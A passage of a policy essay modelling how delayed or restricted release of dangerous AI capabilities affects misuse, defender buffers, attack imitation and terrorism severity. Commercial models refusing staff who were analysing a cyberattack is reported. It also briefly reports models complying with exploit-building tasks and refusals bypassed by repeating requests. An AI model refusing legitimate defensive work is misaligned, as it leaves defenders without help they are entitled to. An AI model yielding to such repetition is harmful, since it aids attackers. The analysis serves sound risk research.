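Here q is how useful the model is to the group, and the exponential is the chance that the group would still have had no substitute. After one year at Commey's rates, publication adds 0.39q for adversaries and 0.50q for defenders. Opportunists hardly look for substitutes, so they gain almost the full q, and a restriction delays them most.

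But publication can easily add more for adversaries than for defenders. If adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at a rate of 1.5, publication adds 3.7 times as much for the adversaries, because most of the defenders would have found a substitute anyway.

Commey ranks the policies by their welfare W:

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I

The benefits b(t) include privacy, competition and local control, and ρ is the discount rate. I is a one-off loss, included because nobody can take back published parameters. The harm H(t) has two parts: a steady flow of opportunistic misuse, and a part that grows at an increasing rate as adversaries' capabilities exceed defenders' by more.

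In a simpler version, harm rises in direct proportion to capability. The faster sophisticated adversaries find substitutes, the better publication looks, because withholding the model keeps less from them. Publication becomes the better policy when s exceeds

s* = ρθ / (1 − θ)

θ is the net disadvantage publication would have if these adversaries could never get a substitute, divided by the total harm they would do with the published model. If θ is one half and ρ is 0.35 a year, publication is better when their average wait for a substitute is shorter than 2.9 years. If θ is one or more, because opportunistic misuse is severe or the permanent losses are large, control is better however quickly they find substitutes.

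The defender-first window is useful as a head start only if defenders install their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If they install it at a rate μ and the window lasts τ years, the chance of this is

μ/(μ + s) × (1 − exp(−(μ + s)τ))

If defenders need about five months on average, as with Commey's illustrative μ of 2.5 a year, a one-year window succeeds 70 per cent of the time. If defenders need two years on average and adversaries three months, it succeeds 11 per cent of the time, and an endless window would hardly do better. The formula leaves out leaks from the chosen defenders, which is a serious gap given how quickly Mythos leaked.

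With every input at its illustrative value, the best policy is a window of 1.72 years. It does slightly better than immediate publication with safeguards and much better than permanent control. Commey warns against treating this length as a recommendation, because it is close to the two-year maximum the calculation allowed.

None of these inputs comes from data, so Commey also tried 2,048 combinations of values for thirteen of them. Publication with safeguards was best in 43.6 per cent of the combinations, the window in 31.3 per cent, control in 18.3 per cent and publication with hardly any safeguards in 6.8 per cent. The table shows the share of combinations in which control was best when a given input was in the lowest or highest quarter of its range.

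| Input | Lowest quarter | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| How fast sophisticated adversaries find substitutes, relative to defenders | 25.3% | 12.9% |
| Amount of opportunistic misuse | 2.5% | 38.2% |
| Benefits of wider access | 31.5% | 6.5% |

The case for control therefore depends more on the large number of opportunists than on how quickly professionals get round the controls. But the percentages are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges. Control was best in 7.7 per cent of combinations when Commey narrowed the ranges and in 32.3 per cent when he widened them.

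The model probably overstates how much control reduces misuse. It treats each group's search for a substitute as independent, but an open-weight release by a rival gives everybody a substitute on the same day. While control lasts, opportunistic misuse stays at 4 per cent of what it would be after publication with hardly any safeguards. With lags of four to seven months, a single company could not keep misuse that low for long.

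The model also doesn't count sophisticated attackers individually, but treats them as one group that gets the capability together. It includes a catastrophe only as an assumed loss in the total. Its results are therefore more useful for limited, repeated attacks than for terminal ones.

Restrictions sometimes delay defenders. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the models refused because the material looked like an attack. The staff finished the work by running GLM-5.2 on their own machines. Commey points out that nobody has measured how often this happens.

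### Which measures delay whom

Different measures act on different people. The table sorts the main ones by what they change.

| Measure | What it changes | Whom it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|
| Security against theft of the parameters | Postpones first access outside the developer | States, rivals and other well-resourced thieves |
| Staged release and identity checks | Slow the later spread | People with no other route |
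| Limits on chips and rented computing | Slow the later spread by delaying substitutes | Rival developers, and everyone who waits for their models |
| Safeguards in open-weight models | Reduce the number of attempts | Casual misusers |
| Screening of DNA orders and laboratory equipment | Lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds | Anyone who needs those inputs |

Security against theft can matter a lot if a few capable groups are the main danger. In the unequal case of the opening example, delaying the ten by three months would prevent 2.25 attacks. A restriction that held back only the other thousand would have to last two and a quarter years to prevent as many.

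The length of staged releases has varied widely. OpenAI waited 264 days after announcing GPT-2 to publish its largest version. Moonshot offered its Kimi K3 model online in July 2026 and published the parameters eleven days later. Pilz and colleagues suggest that cloud companies should check who their customers are and watch for suspicious activity. These checks do not cover someone who runs a published model on a private machine.

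Similarly, limits on chips may delay a foreign company's next model, but they cannot stop the company from publishing one it has already trained.

Sophisticated users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, but safeguards may still deter people who don't know how to remove them or don't want to make the effort. Commey uses an illustrative figure of 62 per cent for the share of opportunistic misuse that safeguards prevent. Recent tests suggest that this is too high for cyberattacks. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but complied with all ten tasks that involved building an exploit without an obviously malicious purpose. AISI overcame the occasional refusals of another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, by repeating the request a few times.

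Screening of physical inputs, by contrast, can stop people who already have the model. Pilz and colleagues give the example of checks on DNA orders, which could prevent someone from making a pathogen even if the necessary knowledge were widely available. If screening stopped half of all attempts in the opening example, it would prevent five attacks a year, whether the danger came from the ten or from the thousand. However, a well-funded group might be better at evading the checks, in which case the number of attacks prevented would again depend partly on where the danger came from.

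### Do the most capable attackers want mass harm?

For the ten to account for 90 per cent of attacks, each would have to make 900 times as many as the average member of the other thousand. Skill might explain part of this. But even if their attempts were twenty times as likely to succeed, they would have to try 45 times as often, so the most capable actors would also have to be much keener to attack.

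That is plausible for theft and extortion, since professional criminals acquire their skills in order to use them. It is less plausible for mass killing, because states can expect retaliation and extortionists need victims who can pay.

Some groups have had both the wish to cause mass harm and considerable resources. Bostrom gives two examples, Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda. Pilz and colleagues include major terrorist groups among those who might steal a model's parameters, but they describe no case of one doing so. Bostrom's two examples are also a small sample, and probably a biased one, because less capable people with the same wishes would leave little trace.

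In theory, wanting to attack could make an actor more likely to get round a restriction. In Commey's model, actors who value access more put more effort into finding a substitute. If effort is their only way to get one and their costs are equal, an actor who values access eight times as much finds a substitute between two and eight times as fast. The actors who get round a restriction could therefore be unusually determined, even if wealth and malice were unrelated. But people also value access for harmless reasons, as the outsiders who got into Mythos seem to have done.

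For attacks whose harms add up, a moderate link would hardly matter. If each of the ten were eleven times as dangerous as each of the thousand, the ten would carry out about one of the ten attacks a year, and holding back the thousand for six months would still prevent 4.5 attacks instead of five. For a terminal attack, however, the same link would raise the chance of disaster during the restriction from 4.8 per cent to 39 per cent.

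## What if defences improve while the capability spreads?

The calculations so far treat every month of access as equally dangerous. That is wrong if software companies are fixing flaws or governments are stockpiling vaccines, because an attack that would work this year may fail next year. A delay then removes the months of access in which attacks are most likely to succeed.

Let s(t) be the share of attacks at time t that the new defences fail to stop. It is 1 before anybody has built them and 0 once they stop everything. The number of actor-years then gives way to *exposure*:

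exposure = ∫ N(t) × s(t) dt

An actor-year counts in full when s is 1 and hardly at all when s is close to 0. The earlier formulas still hold if exposure replaces A and λ means the attack rate without the new defences.

### Six months out of twenty-four

Suppose everybody gets a capability on the day it is released, and defences against it improve at a constant rate from nonexistent to complete over the next 24 months. A *full-risk month* is a month when every actor has the capability and no new defences stop them.

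If release is immediate, s falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 over 24 months, so exposure is the area under that line, 24 × 1 / 2 = 12 full-risk months. If release comes after 6 months, s starts at 0.75 and reaches 0 over the remaining 18 months, so exposure is 18 × 0.75 / 2 = 6.75 full-risk months. Delaying release by a quarter of the period therefore removes 44 per cent of the exposure.

A delay of d months leaves (1 − d/24)² of the original exposure. The first month of delay removes almost one full-risk month of exposure, while the last removes about a fiftieth of one. A seven-month delay roughly halves the total.

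The six-month delay prevents 44 per cent of the harm from repeatable attacks, whatever the attack rate. Its benefit against a terminal attack depends on the total hazard, which is all the actors' combined attack rate before defences improve.

| Total hazard | Chance of a terminal attack, release in month 0 | Release in month 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 a month | 45.1% | 28.6% |
| 0.5 a month | 99.8% | 96.6% |

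At the higher hazard, the remaining 6.75 full-risk months still give an attacker far more time than needed. Cutting the risk below 10 per cent would take a delay of about 14 months at the lower hazard and 21 months at the higher one, by which time the defences would be nearly complete.

Assuming complete defences is optimistic. If defences stop improving after 24 months, when they block 80 per cent of attacks, the six-month delay gives a one-time reduction of 5.4 full-risk months, but exposure keeps accumulating at 2.4 full-risk months a year. Over ten years, the delay reduces total exposure by only 16 per cent.

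### When the delay buys nothing

If defenders start work only on the day of release, s is 1 on that day, whenever it comes. The restriction then postpones the exposure but leaves it at 12 full-risk months. If they work at half speed during the six-month restriction and at full speed afterwards, exposure falls to 9.2.

A restriction can even make matters worse, because some attackers get round it while defenders wait. Let r be the speed of defensive work under the restriction, relative to its speed after release. Let ℓ be the share of the total attack rate that belongs to people who get round the restriction immediately. Each step of defensive progress takes 1/r times as long under the restriction, with a share ℓ of the danger present, so the exposure during that step is ℓ/r of what it would have been after release. The restriction therefore lowers exposure exactly when

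r > ℓ

This holds for any length of delay and any path of improvement. In the earlier example, ten actors escape a restriction and 1,000 don't. If all are equally dangerous, ℓ is 1 per cent, and even slow defensive work makes the restriction worthwhile. If instead the ten account for 90 per cent of the attack rate and defenders work at half speed, a six-month restriction raises exposure from 12 to 14.25.

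Commey considers the extreme case, in which a hostile state already has an equivalent model. Control then does not reduce that state's capability and may take a useful tool away from defenders. It therefore makes sense only if it prevents enough opportunistic misuse or irreversible loss.

However, defenders and adversaries both need time to put a published model to effective use. When Commey added this delay and kept the other inputs at their illustrative values, immediate release with safeguards beat a defender-first window only if defenders could use the published model effectively sooner than sophisticated adversaries could.

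### What defenders can do with the time

Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given level of diffusion. They sort measures by where each one acts on the path from the use of an AI system to an initial harm and then to its wider impact. Each kind of measure lowers a different quantity in the model.

| Kind of measure | What it lowers | Example for an AI-written phishing attack on a company |
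|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | λ, through fewer attempts | Making staff contact details harder to find |
| Defence | s, the share of attempts that get through | Training staff, and requiring a colleague's approval to open sensitive files |
| Remedy | D, the damage from a success | Planting false documents among the real ones, so that thieves cannot trust what they stole |

For repeatable attacks these effects multiply, so three measures that each halve a different quantity reduce the harm to an eighth. Remedies can't lower the chance of a terminal attack, but they may let society survive an attack that would otherwise have been terminal. Backup power in hospitals, for example, makes an attack on the electricity grid slightly more survivable.

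Adaptation also takes organisation. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle in which people identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out and check whether it worked. They call a society's capacity to run this cycle its *resilience*. As an example of starting early, they mention the American research agencies DARPA and ARPA-H, which invested in protecting infrastructure before AI tools for finding software flaws had spread widely.

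The cycle often stalls at the last step, because the people who must act don't know about the danger, lack the money and staff, or depend on other countries to act too. Countries took decades to introduce measures against smoking after its dangers were widely understood, which is a discouraging precedent for a plan that relies on a few months' delay.

### Lasting denial or a limited delay

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that defences against the worst attacks would improve fast enough. A new pathogen spreads by itself while researchers are still looking for a cure. Power and water systems may run software with known flaws for years or decades, because operators cannot interrupt the service or the company that wrote the software no longer exists. Hendrycks and colleagues would spread a technology widely if it favours defenders, and restrict it if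 it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe.

Their nonproliferation proposal covers chips, model parameters and hosted models:

- Governments would license sales of advanced chips and track where each chip is. Firmware could disable a chip that turned up in the wrong country.
- Developers would guard their parameters against terrorists and disloyal staff. They would not try to keep out the most capable states, which could take years and drive away foreign researchers.
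- Companies that host models would block dangerous requests and check who their customers are. Developers would be presumed partly liable for serious misuse.

They also want an international agreement not to publish the parameters of any model that matches an expert virologist.

This plan leaves the capability with powerful states and relies on deterrence to restrain them. It works only if the people the restrictions reach account for most of the attack rate, and if the few who slip through do not already bring the risk close to its maximum. Hendrycks and colleagues say that chip firmware would reduce the expected number of working smuggled chips, which is worth doing if each extra holder adds risk. So the plan needs the risk from terrorists to be close to per-actor, however destructive a single attack would be. A determined group among the first holders would defeat it. If defences do not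 improve, the restrictions also have to last, because s never falls and a temporary restriction only postpones the harm.

Toner thinks efforts to permanently keep a dangerous capability from spreading will fail. She separates *frontier targets*, such as tracking who can build the most advanced systems, from *fixed-capability targets*, such as stopping novices from recreating smallpox. Reaching the frontier stays expensive, but reaching any fixed level of capability gets cheaper. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small bomb kept shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to suspect anyone with enough land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

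Toner proposes using the *adaptation buffer*, the time between a capability's first appearance or clear forecast and its wide availability. Limited restrictions can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide availability, and better forecasts can lengthen it by letting preparation start earlier. In the 24-month example, a warning six months before release cuts exposure to 6.75, the same as a six-month delay, without delaying the model's release. Combining the two cuts it to 3. Toner therefore welcomes AI companies' experiments on how much their models help people make biological weapons. When she wrote, she thought the forecast for models that help novices create known pathogens was already clear enough that preparation should begin.

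How much a buffer helps depends on its length relative to the time defenders need. Four months, roughly the recent lag of open-weight models, would remove 31 per cent of the exposure if the defences took two years to build. It would remove less than 7 per cent if they took ten years, as they might for a neglected power grid. Much of Toner's disagreement with Hendrycks and colleagues is about this ratio, which probably differs greatly between a web browser and a vaccine.

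Toner's plan also depends on the early leaks not deciding the outcome. At a total hazard of 0.5 a month, a well-used six-month buffer hardly changes the chance of a terminal attack.

She is pessimistic about society's chances if progress is so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic upheaval and AI systems that escape human control. She also warns that critical infrastructure may be extremely hard to fix, and that a new technique might turn models that are already public into much better hackers. In that case there would be no buffer unless somebody had predicted the technique. Her argument covers only misuse by people, and she is less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that try to take control themselves.

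Kapoor and Narayanan, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, favour resilience more strongly than Toner does. They call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. Enforcing nonproliferation would mean limiting open-weight models and even paid access to hosted ones, and they expect governments to demand wider powers with each new technology.

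Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is cybersecurity. Companies responded to computer worms by paying people to report flaws, improving their browsers and operating systems, and getting better at issuing fixes. Governments did not restrict who could use the internet. Programs that find software flaws far faster than any person have been free for years, and they became standard tools for defenders, who have better access to their own systems than attackers do. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the change was painful and that, for a time, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites.

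The precedent fits limited attacks with per-actor risk. Society could lose some shopping sites for a day and learn how to protect them, but it could not learn from a terminal attack. The biological measures that Kapoor and Narayanan recommend avoid this difficulty, because screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials can stop even the first attempt. These measures are also the best hope if a determined attacker is among the first to get the capability, but they have to be in place beforehand.

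Kapoor and Narayanan concede that governments have been poor at building resilience. It requires new laws, funding and cooperation between many agencies, while a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. They also accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time, and that restricting access might help in the short run. Their position on short delays is therefore close to Toner's, and the main dispute is about restrictions meant to last.

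### Did defenders use the Mythos buffer?

Anthropic tried to create a buffer of this kind by restricting the release of Mythos in April 2026. In a programme called Project Glasswing, about 50 partners used the model to search for flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws by late May. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as an earlier Anthropic model had helped it find two versions before.

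Fixing other people's software went much more slowly. Anthropic scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers. Maintainers had fixed 75 of the about 530 serious flaws it had reported to them. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

It was still early, since maintainers normally get 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it. But the backlog remained on 2 November, when Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 reported flaws of all severities in open-source projects and knew of fixes for 629, or 12 per cent. At the average pace since April, fixing the rest would take at least four years.

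These figures come from Anthropic, which makes the model. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that Anthropic asked people to trust its numbers without releasing the details. Patrick Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Anthropic's records in September and found 421 fixes on its dashboard but 202 in its detailed list. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as serious and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. By November Anthropic's total findings had grown by almost 12,000, but its detailed list showed only 15 more fixes, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but the comparison uses Anthropic's published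 data.

Companies that repair their own products have moved faster. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), Microsoft had issued more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026 by mid-November, compared with about 100 a month the year before. Anthropic's business customers used a less capable, generally available model to fix over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own code.

None of these counts measures s(t) directly. An attacker may need only one open flaw, so fixing 12 per cent of them could leave s almost unchanged. But attackers may never find most of the unfixed flaws. Of the flaws credited to Anthropic, VulnCheck knew of only two that anyone had exploited. However, according to Hackaday, the developers of OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers, have seen several cases where a different researcher independently found a flaw that AI had already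 identified. Attackers with similar models could presumably do the same.

The counts do show that a shortage of people, more than a lack of access to the model, limited the pace in open-source software. Withholding Mythos from volunteer maintainers may have slowed them little, so r could be close to 1, but checking and fixing all the flaws takes so long that a few months' delay covers only a small part of the work. Paying more people to do it would probably have made the same delay worth more.

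### When the dam breaks

Kapoor and Narayanan also warn that if society relies on nonproliferation, the damage may be greater when it eventually fails. A single breakthrough that made models cheaper to train could put the capability in many hands at once.

Suppose that, without any restriction, the number of holders rises evenly from zero to its full level over 24 months, and that defenders start work immediately and finish in the same 24 months. Few people hold the capability while defences are weak, so exposure is only 4 full-risk months. Now suppose a restriction keeps everyone out for 12 months and then fails completely. The number of holders jumps to half its full level, which it would have reached by then without the restriction, and continues to rise as before.

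| | Exposure in full-risk months | Chance of a terminal attack at a total hazard of 0.05 a month |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 4 | 18.1% |
| Restriction fails, defenders worked at full speed | 2 | 9.5% |
| Restriction fails, defenders worked at half speed | 5 | 22.1% |
| Restriction fails, defenders did nothing | 9.5 | 37.8% |

So the objection is sound if the restriction makes defenders complacent. Gradual spread acts as a buffer, which is lost if the restriction fails suddenly. In this example, defenders have to keep up at least 64 per cent of their normal speed, or society would have been safer without the restriction. Many simultaneous attacks could make the result worse by overwhelming hospitals or repair crews, so that each attack does more damage.

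But a sudden failure does great harm only if the restriction has held for a long time. If the restriction fails after three months instead of twelve and defenders did nothing, exposure is 5.5 instead of 9.5. Kapoor and Narayanan argue elsewhere in the essay that nonproliferation can buy a few months at most and would constantly erode. A restriction that leaks so steadily is unlikely to end with the capability spreading widely all at once, and defenders would be reminded by each leak that time is short. Their warning applies better to the lasting regime that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, which might hold for years.

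It also assumes that the capability would otherwise have spread gradually. When a developer publishes an open-weight model, thousands of people can get it on the same day, even though no restriction has failed. If the alternative to restriction is immediate publication, a restriction that fails when defenders have not used the delay leaves exposure at 12, the same as publication would have.

A government or company that ends a restriction on purpose can avoid the sudden jump by widening access in stages. Bernardi and colleagues recommend this as a way to give society more time. But it can't widen access gradually if a theft or a rival's breakthrough ends the restriction first, so defenders would have to work throughout the restriction as though it might end the next day.

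## What if one attack changes the next?

So far we have assumed that one attack doesn't change how likely or damaging the next one is. But real attacks can inspire imitators or frighten a government into acting. They also vary enormously in size, and several at once may be more than hospitals or repair crews can handle. Each of these changes the value of a delay.

### Attacks that inspire others

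Suppose each attack prompts n further attacks on average, and each of those prompts n more. If n is below 1, one original attack leads to a total of

1 + n + n² + n³ + … = 1 / (1 − n)

attacks. The total is 1.25 at n = 0.2 and 2 at n = 0.5. Statisticians call n the *branching ratio*. It is also the share of all attacks that earlier ones triggered, as *Field master equation theory of the self-excited Hawkes process* (2020) explains. Above 1, a wave of attacks can keep growing until something brings n down.

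If n is constant and attacks are repeatable, each actor-year removed prevents Dλ/(1 − n) of harm instead of Dλ. A restriction still prevents the same share of the harm, but the total harm is larger. A terminal attack leaves nobody to imitate it, so imitation affects the risk of a terminal attack only if smaller attacks inspire bigger ones.

However, n probably rises with the number of capable actors, because people inspired by an attack can imitate it only if they have the capability. Suppose n is 0.2 with 100 capable actors and 0.5 with 250, and each actor makes 0.02 unprompted attacks a year. The 100 actors then make 2.5 attacks a year in total, and the 250 make 10. Keeping the number of actors at 100 prevents 7.5 attacks a year, compared with 3 if nobody imitated anyone.

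Slower spread has some value even when it cannot stop the first attacker, because the people who would have copied the attack may not have access yet.

### How strong is imitation?

In November 1971, a man known as D.B. Cooper hijacked an American airliner, extorted $200,000 and escaped by parachute. Nobody ever found him, and many more hijackings for money soon followed.

*Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) describes an earlier study by Holden of American hijackings between 1968 and 1972. On average, each successful hijacking for extortion prompted two further attempts, with a median delay of 44 days, and each successful hijacking for transport, often to Cuba, prompted 0.75. Failed attempts had no detectable effect on later ones.

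Because many attempts failed, two further attempts per success does not mean that n was 2. Holden attributed 85 per cent of the extortion attempts and 53 per cent of the transport attempts to imitation. On those figures, imitation multiplied the number of extortion attempts by about 6.7 and the number of transport attempts by about 2.1.

Dugan and colleagues, who compiled 1,101 attempts from around the world, also found that hijackings became more frequent after a cluster of successes but not after a cluster of failures. If only successes inspire imitators, better defences reduce the number of attempts as well as the share that succeed. Suppose half of all attempts succeed and each success prompts one more attempt, so that n is 0.5. Halving the success rate then cuts the number of successful attacks by two thirds.

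The evidence on mass shootings is more disputed. In *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings* (2015), Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues fitted a model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of another. Their data included 176 American mass killings from 2006 to 2013, each involving firearms and at least four deaths. Each killing prompted an estimated 0.30 more, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.56, and the effect lasted 13 days on average. For 188 school shootings, the estimate was 0.22.

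They found no significant effect for shootings that killed three people or fewer, perhaps because such events are too common to attract much attention. But the estimate for these shootings was 0.28, with an interval from zero to 0.62, so the data hardly show that small shootings are less contagious.

Adam Lankford and Sara Tomek studied the same mass killings and found no short-term contagion. According to the University of Alabama, they compared the clusters in the data with those in 500 simulations that used random dates. In one test, they counted how many killings came within 14 days of the previous one.

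Towers, Mubayi and Castillo-Chavez (2018) showed in a reply, *Detecting the contagion effect in mass killings*, why that test could easily miss the effect. Their contagion model predicts that 71 per cent of killings come within 14 days of the previous one, compared with 69 per cent expected by chance alone. Contagion would mostly move killings from the second week into the first few days, which a 14-day count cannot detect. The reply is convincing about this test, but it does not rule out other causes of clustering.

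Boyd and Molyneux (2021), in *Assessing the contagiousness of mass shootings with nonparametric Hawkes processes*, dropped the assumption that the effect fades at a steady exponential rate. They estimated that each shooting leads to between 0.46 and 0.90 more on average, depending on which of four datasets they used. But their model assumes that shootings not inspired by earlier ones occur at a constant rate. If shootings became more common for some other reason, the model could wrongly count part of the rise as imitation.

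News coverage is the most likely route for imitation, because few shooters have witnessed an earlier attack. Jetter and Walker (2018), in *The Effect of Media Coverage on Mass Shootings*, estimated that coverage caused about three shootings in the following week, or 55 per cent of the shootings in their sample. Fox and colleagues found that shootings increased coverage but that coverage had little short-term effect on shootings.

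*When severe violence becomes a script*, a paper on media exposure and violence, argues that studies of the subject often measure different things. Some examine whether the overall rate rises after an attack, and others whether a particular offender copied a particular predecessor. This difference may explain some of the disagreement, but not the dispute between Towers and Lankford, who studied the same question using the same data.

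How long the urge to imitate lasts matters as much as its strength. If it fades over 13 days on average, only 1 per cent of it remains after two months, so even a short delay would outlast it. But *Modeling Perpetrators' Fate-to-Fate Contagion in Public Mass Shootings In The United States* (Diouane and Silver, 2026) cites a study of shooters who took an earlier shooter as a role model. Nearly 80 per cent of them attacked more than a year after their role model, and the average gap was about eight years. A six-month restriction would do little to stop attackers like these.

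Diouane and Silver also point out that shootings take planning and weapons, which may leave too little time for short-term contagion. A tool that cut preparation from months to days could let more people act before the urge faded. In that case, n would be higher than an estimate based on the shooting data.

Terrorist attacks cluster too, though imitation is only one possible reason. *Self-exciting hurdle models for terrorist activity* (Porter and White, 2012) found that attacks in Indonesia, including what is now Timor-Leste, bunched together more than seasons and long-term trends could explain. Some bunching may come from one group that succeeds and tries again, a pattern that *Flexible multivariate spatio-temporal Hawkes process models of terrorism* (2022) also describes. Such a group already has the capability, so slowing the capability's spread to others would not prevent the repeat attacks.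 The strength of the clustering also varies by region, according to *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019), so an estimate of n from one setting may not hold in another.

### What a first attack sets in motion

An attack can also make later ones less likely if it leads to new rules and spending. It can even make its method unusable, as when a software company patches the flaw the attacker used.

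Suppose 50 actors get a capability at once, 1,000 others could get it too, and each actor with access makes 0.02 attacks a year on average. The first attack triggers a reaction that takes two years to build and then cuts the attack rate by 80 per cent. The table gives the approximate number of attacks over ten years, assuming the first attack comes after exactly the average wait, which is one year when only the 50 have access.

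| Who has to wait | Attacks over ten years |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 76 |
| Everybody, for three years | 64 |
| Only the 1,000, for three years | 32 |

Holding back only the 1,000 prevents more than three times as many attacks as holding back everybody. If the 50 get access first, the reaction to their attacks is in place by the time the 1,000 get it. If everybody is held back, no attack prompts a reaction during the delay, so all 1,050 then have access for the two years the reaction takes to build.

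This reverses the usual advice for a terminal attack, which is to prioritize delaying the first access. The reversal holds only if society can survive the first attack and learn from it. A convincing forecast or a harmless demonstration would be a far better trigger for action than an attack, if governments reacted to it as strongly.

The anthrax letters of 2001 show how large such a reaction can be, and how hard it is to tell whether it worked. In September and October that year, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American politicians and news organisations, killing five people and sickening 17. Security Magazine's *2001 Anthrax Attacks Cost $320 Million for Cleanups* reports that the decontamination involved testing 26 buildings and cleaning seven.

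The American government later spent far more, about $60 billion over ten years according to the Combating Terrorism Center at the West Point military academy. One federal institute's biodefence research budget rose from $200 million in 2001 to an average of $1.6 billion a year from 2004. The letters were only part of the cause, since they came just after the attacks of 11 September.

Some of the money bought protection. Ten years later, the country had enough smallpox vaccine for everyone and enough anthrax vaccine to treat about 9.6 million civilians after exposure, according to BioCentury's *Biodefense report card*. But it still had nothing against most of the pathogens at the top of the government's threat lists. Kadlec's *Renewing the Project BioShield Act* describes a ten-year, $5.6 billion fund for medicines and vaccines that had no commercial market. Near the end of that period, the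 government had bought eight products, and another eighty were in advanced development.

The effect on preparedness is less clear. Claims Journal reported in *D.C. Struggles to Ensure Public Spending is Helping U.S. Prepare for Bioterrorism* (2007) that the government could not show how $5 billion for public health departments had improved preparedness. A lack of later attacks would not show that it had improved either. If fatal attacks of this kind happened once in twenty years on average, a country that did nothing would still have a 61 per cent chance of going ten years without one.

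The reaction may even have added to the danger. Scientific American's *Postal Anthrax Aftermath* reports that critics thought the spending had done more harm than good. The FBI alleged that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a biodefence scientist at an army laboratory. If the FBI was right, a large expansion of biodefence research presumably increased the number of capable actors by giving more people the kind of access Ivins had.

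Hijacking offers better evidence that a reaction can work. American airports began screening all passengers and hand luggage in early 1973, and there were eleven hijackings over the next four years. In *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking*, Landes estimated that there would have been 41 to 67 more without screening and the higher chance of arrest. Landes also raised the possibility that hijacking was a fad that would have faded anyway. That is a serious alternative explanation where imitation is strong, because a small fall in n can end a wave.

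Dugan and colleagues found that the security measures they studied reduced non-terrorist hijackings but not terrorist ones. So the reaction to an attack may deter people who want money or a flight to Cuba but do little against those who want mass death. Hamilton and Hamilton (1983), in *Dynamics of terrorism*, studied 16 countries and found some evidence that waves of terrorism were harder to reverse in the richer, more democratic and better educated ones.

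Both reactions were slow. Screening came only after years of frequent hijackings, and much of the biodefence money arrived at least three years after the letters. If a first AI-assisted attack provoked an equally slow response, a lead of four to seven months over open-weight models would end long before the response took effect.

### When attacks differ greatly in size

Most terrorist attacks kill few people or nobody, and a handful kill hundreds or thousands. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, analysed attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2006. The 9,101 attacks that killed at least one person killed 4.35 people on average. The deadliest, at the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001, killed 2,749.

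For attacks with at least 12 deaths, they found that the frequency of attacks with x deaths is roughly proportional to

x^(−2.38)

This is a *power law*. Adding up all the attacks with at least x deaths lowers the exponent by one, so the chance that an attack reaches size x falls as x^(−1.38). Attacks with at least ten times as many deaths are therefore about 24 times rarer. For most familiar quantities, large values become rare faster than this. Clauset and colleagues calculate that if the heights of Americans followed a power law with their actual average, one person would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

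How large is the worst of m attacks likely to be? It will be roughly the size that one attack in m reaches. Setting x^(−1.38) proportional to 1/m and solving for x gives

largest attack ∝ m^(1/1.38) = m^0.72

Doubling the number of attacks therefore makes the worst one about 65 per cent larger, and ten times as many attacks make it about five times as large, because each additional attack is another chance of a very bad outcome.

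The attack on the World Trade Center fits this pattern. For the 547 attacks in the database with at least 12 deaths, the formula gives about a 26 per cent chance that one would be at least as deadly as the World Trade Center attack. So an attack can dominate people's memory of terrorism and still belong to the same category of event as the others.

This matters for the choice between the two structures. Let q be the share of successful attacks that are catastrophic. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then

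1 − exp(−qλA)

which is the earlier formula for a terminal attack with qλ in place of λ. Suppose the capable actors would make 100 attacks over some period, and one attack in a thousand is catastrophic. Somebody will almost certainly attack, but the chance of a catastrophe is only 9.5 per cent, and halving the number of actor-years lowers it to 4.9. The risk of a single catastrophe is therefore still close to per-actor.

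Anyone who argues that "somebody will attack anyway" therefore has to specify how bad that attack will be. The argument supports a first-attacker structure only if a typical early attack is catastrophic, or if the first actors to hold the capability are unusually likely to cause the worst attacks.

The power law also treats attacks as independent draws, although Clauset and colleagues accept that many are related. They found that small attacks had become more frequent in recent years while severe ones had not. That suggests extra attackers may mostly add small attacks, in which case the worst attack would grow more slowly than the formula implies. But the database began including many more domestic attacks in 1998, which could explain part of the change.

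The exponent also depends on the weapon. For deaths and injuries together, it was 2.52 for explosives and 1.5 for chemical and biological weapons. A power law with an exponent below 2 has no finite average. At 1.5, doubling the number of attacks would roughly quadruple the typical total of deaths and injuries, until the size of the population set a limit. This would make each additional holder far more dangerous. But the 1.5 estimate comes from only 19 attacks, and Clauset and colleagues say the casualty count for the largest of them is too high.

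### More attacks than responders can handle

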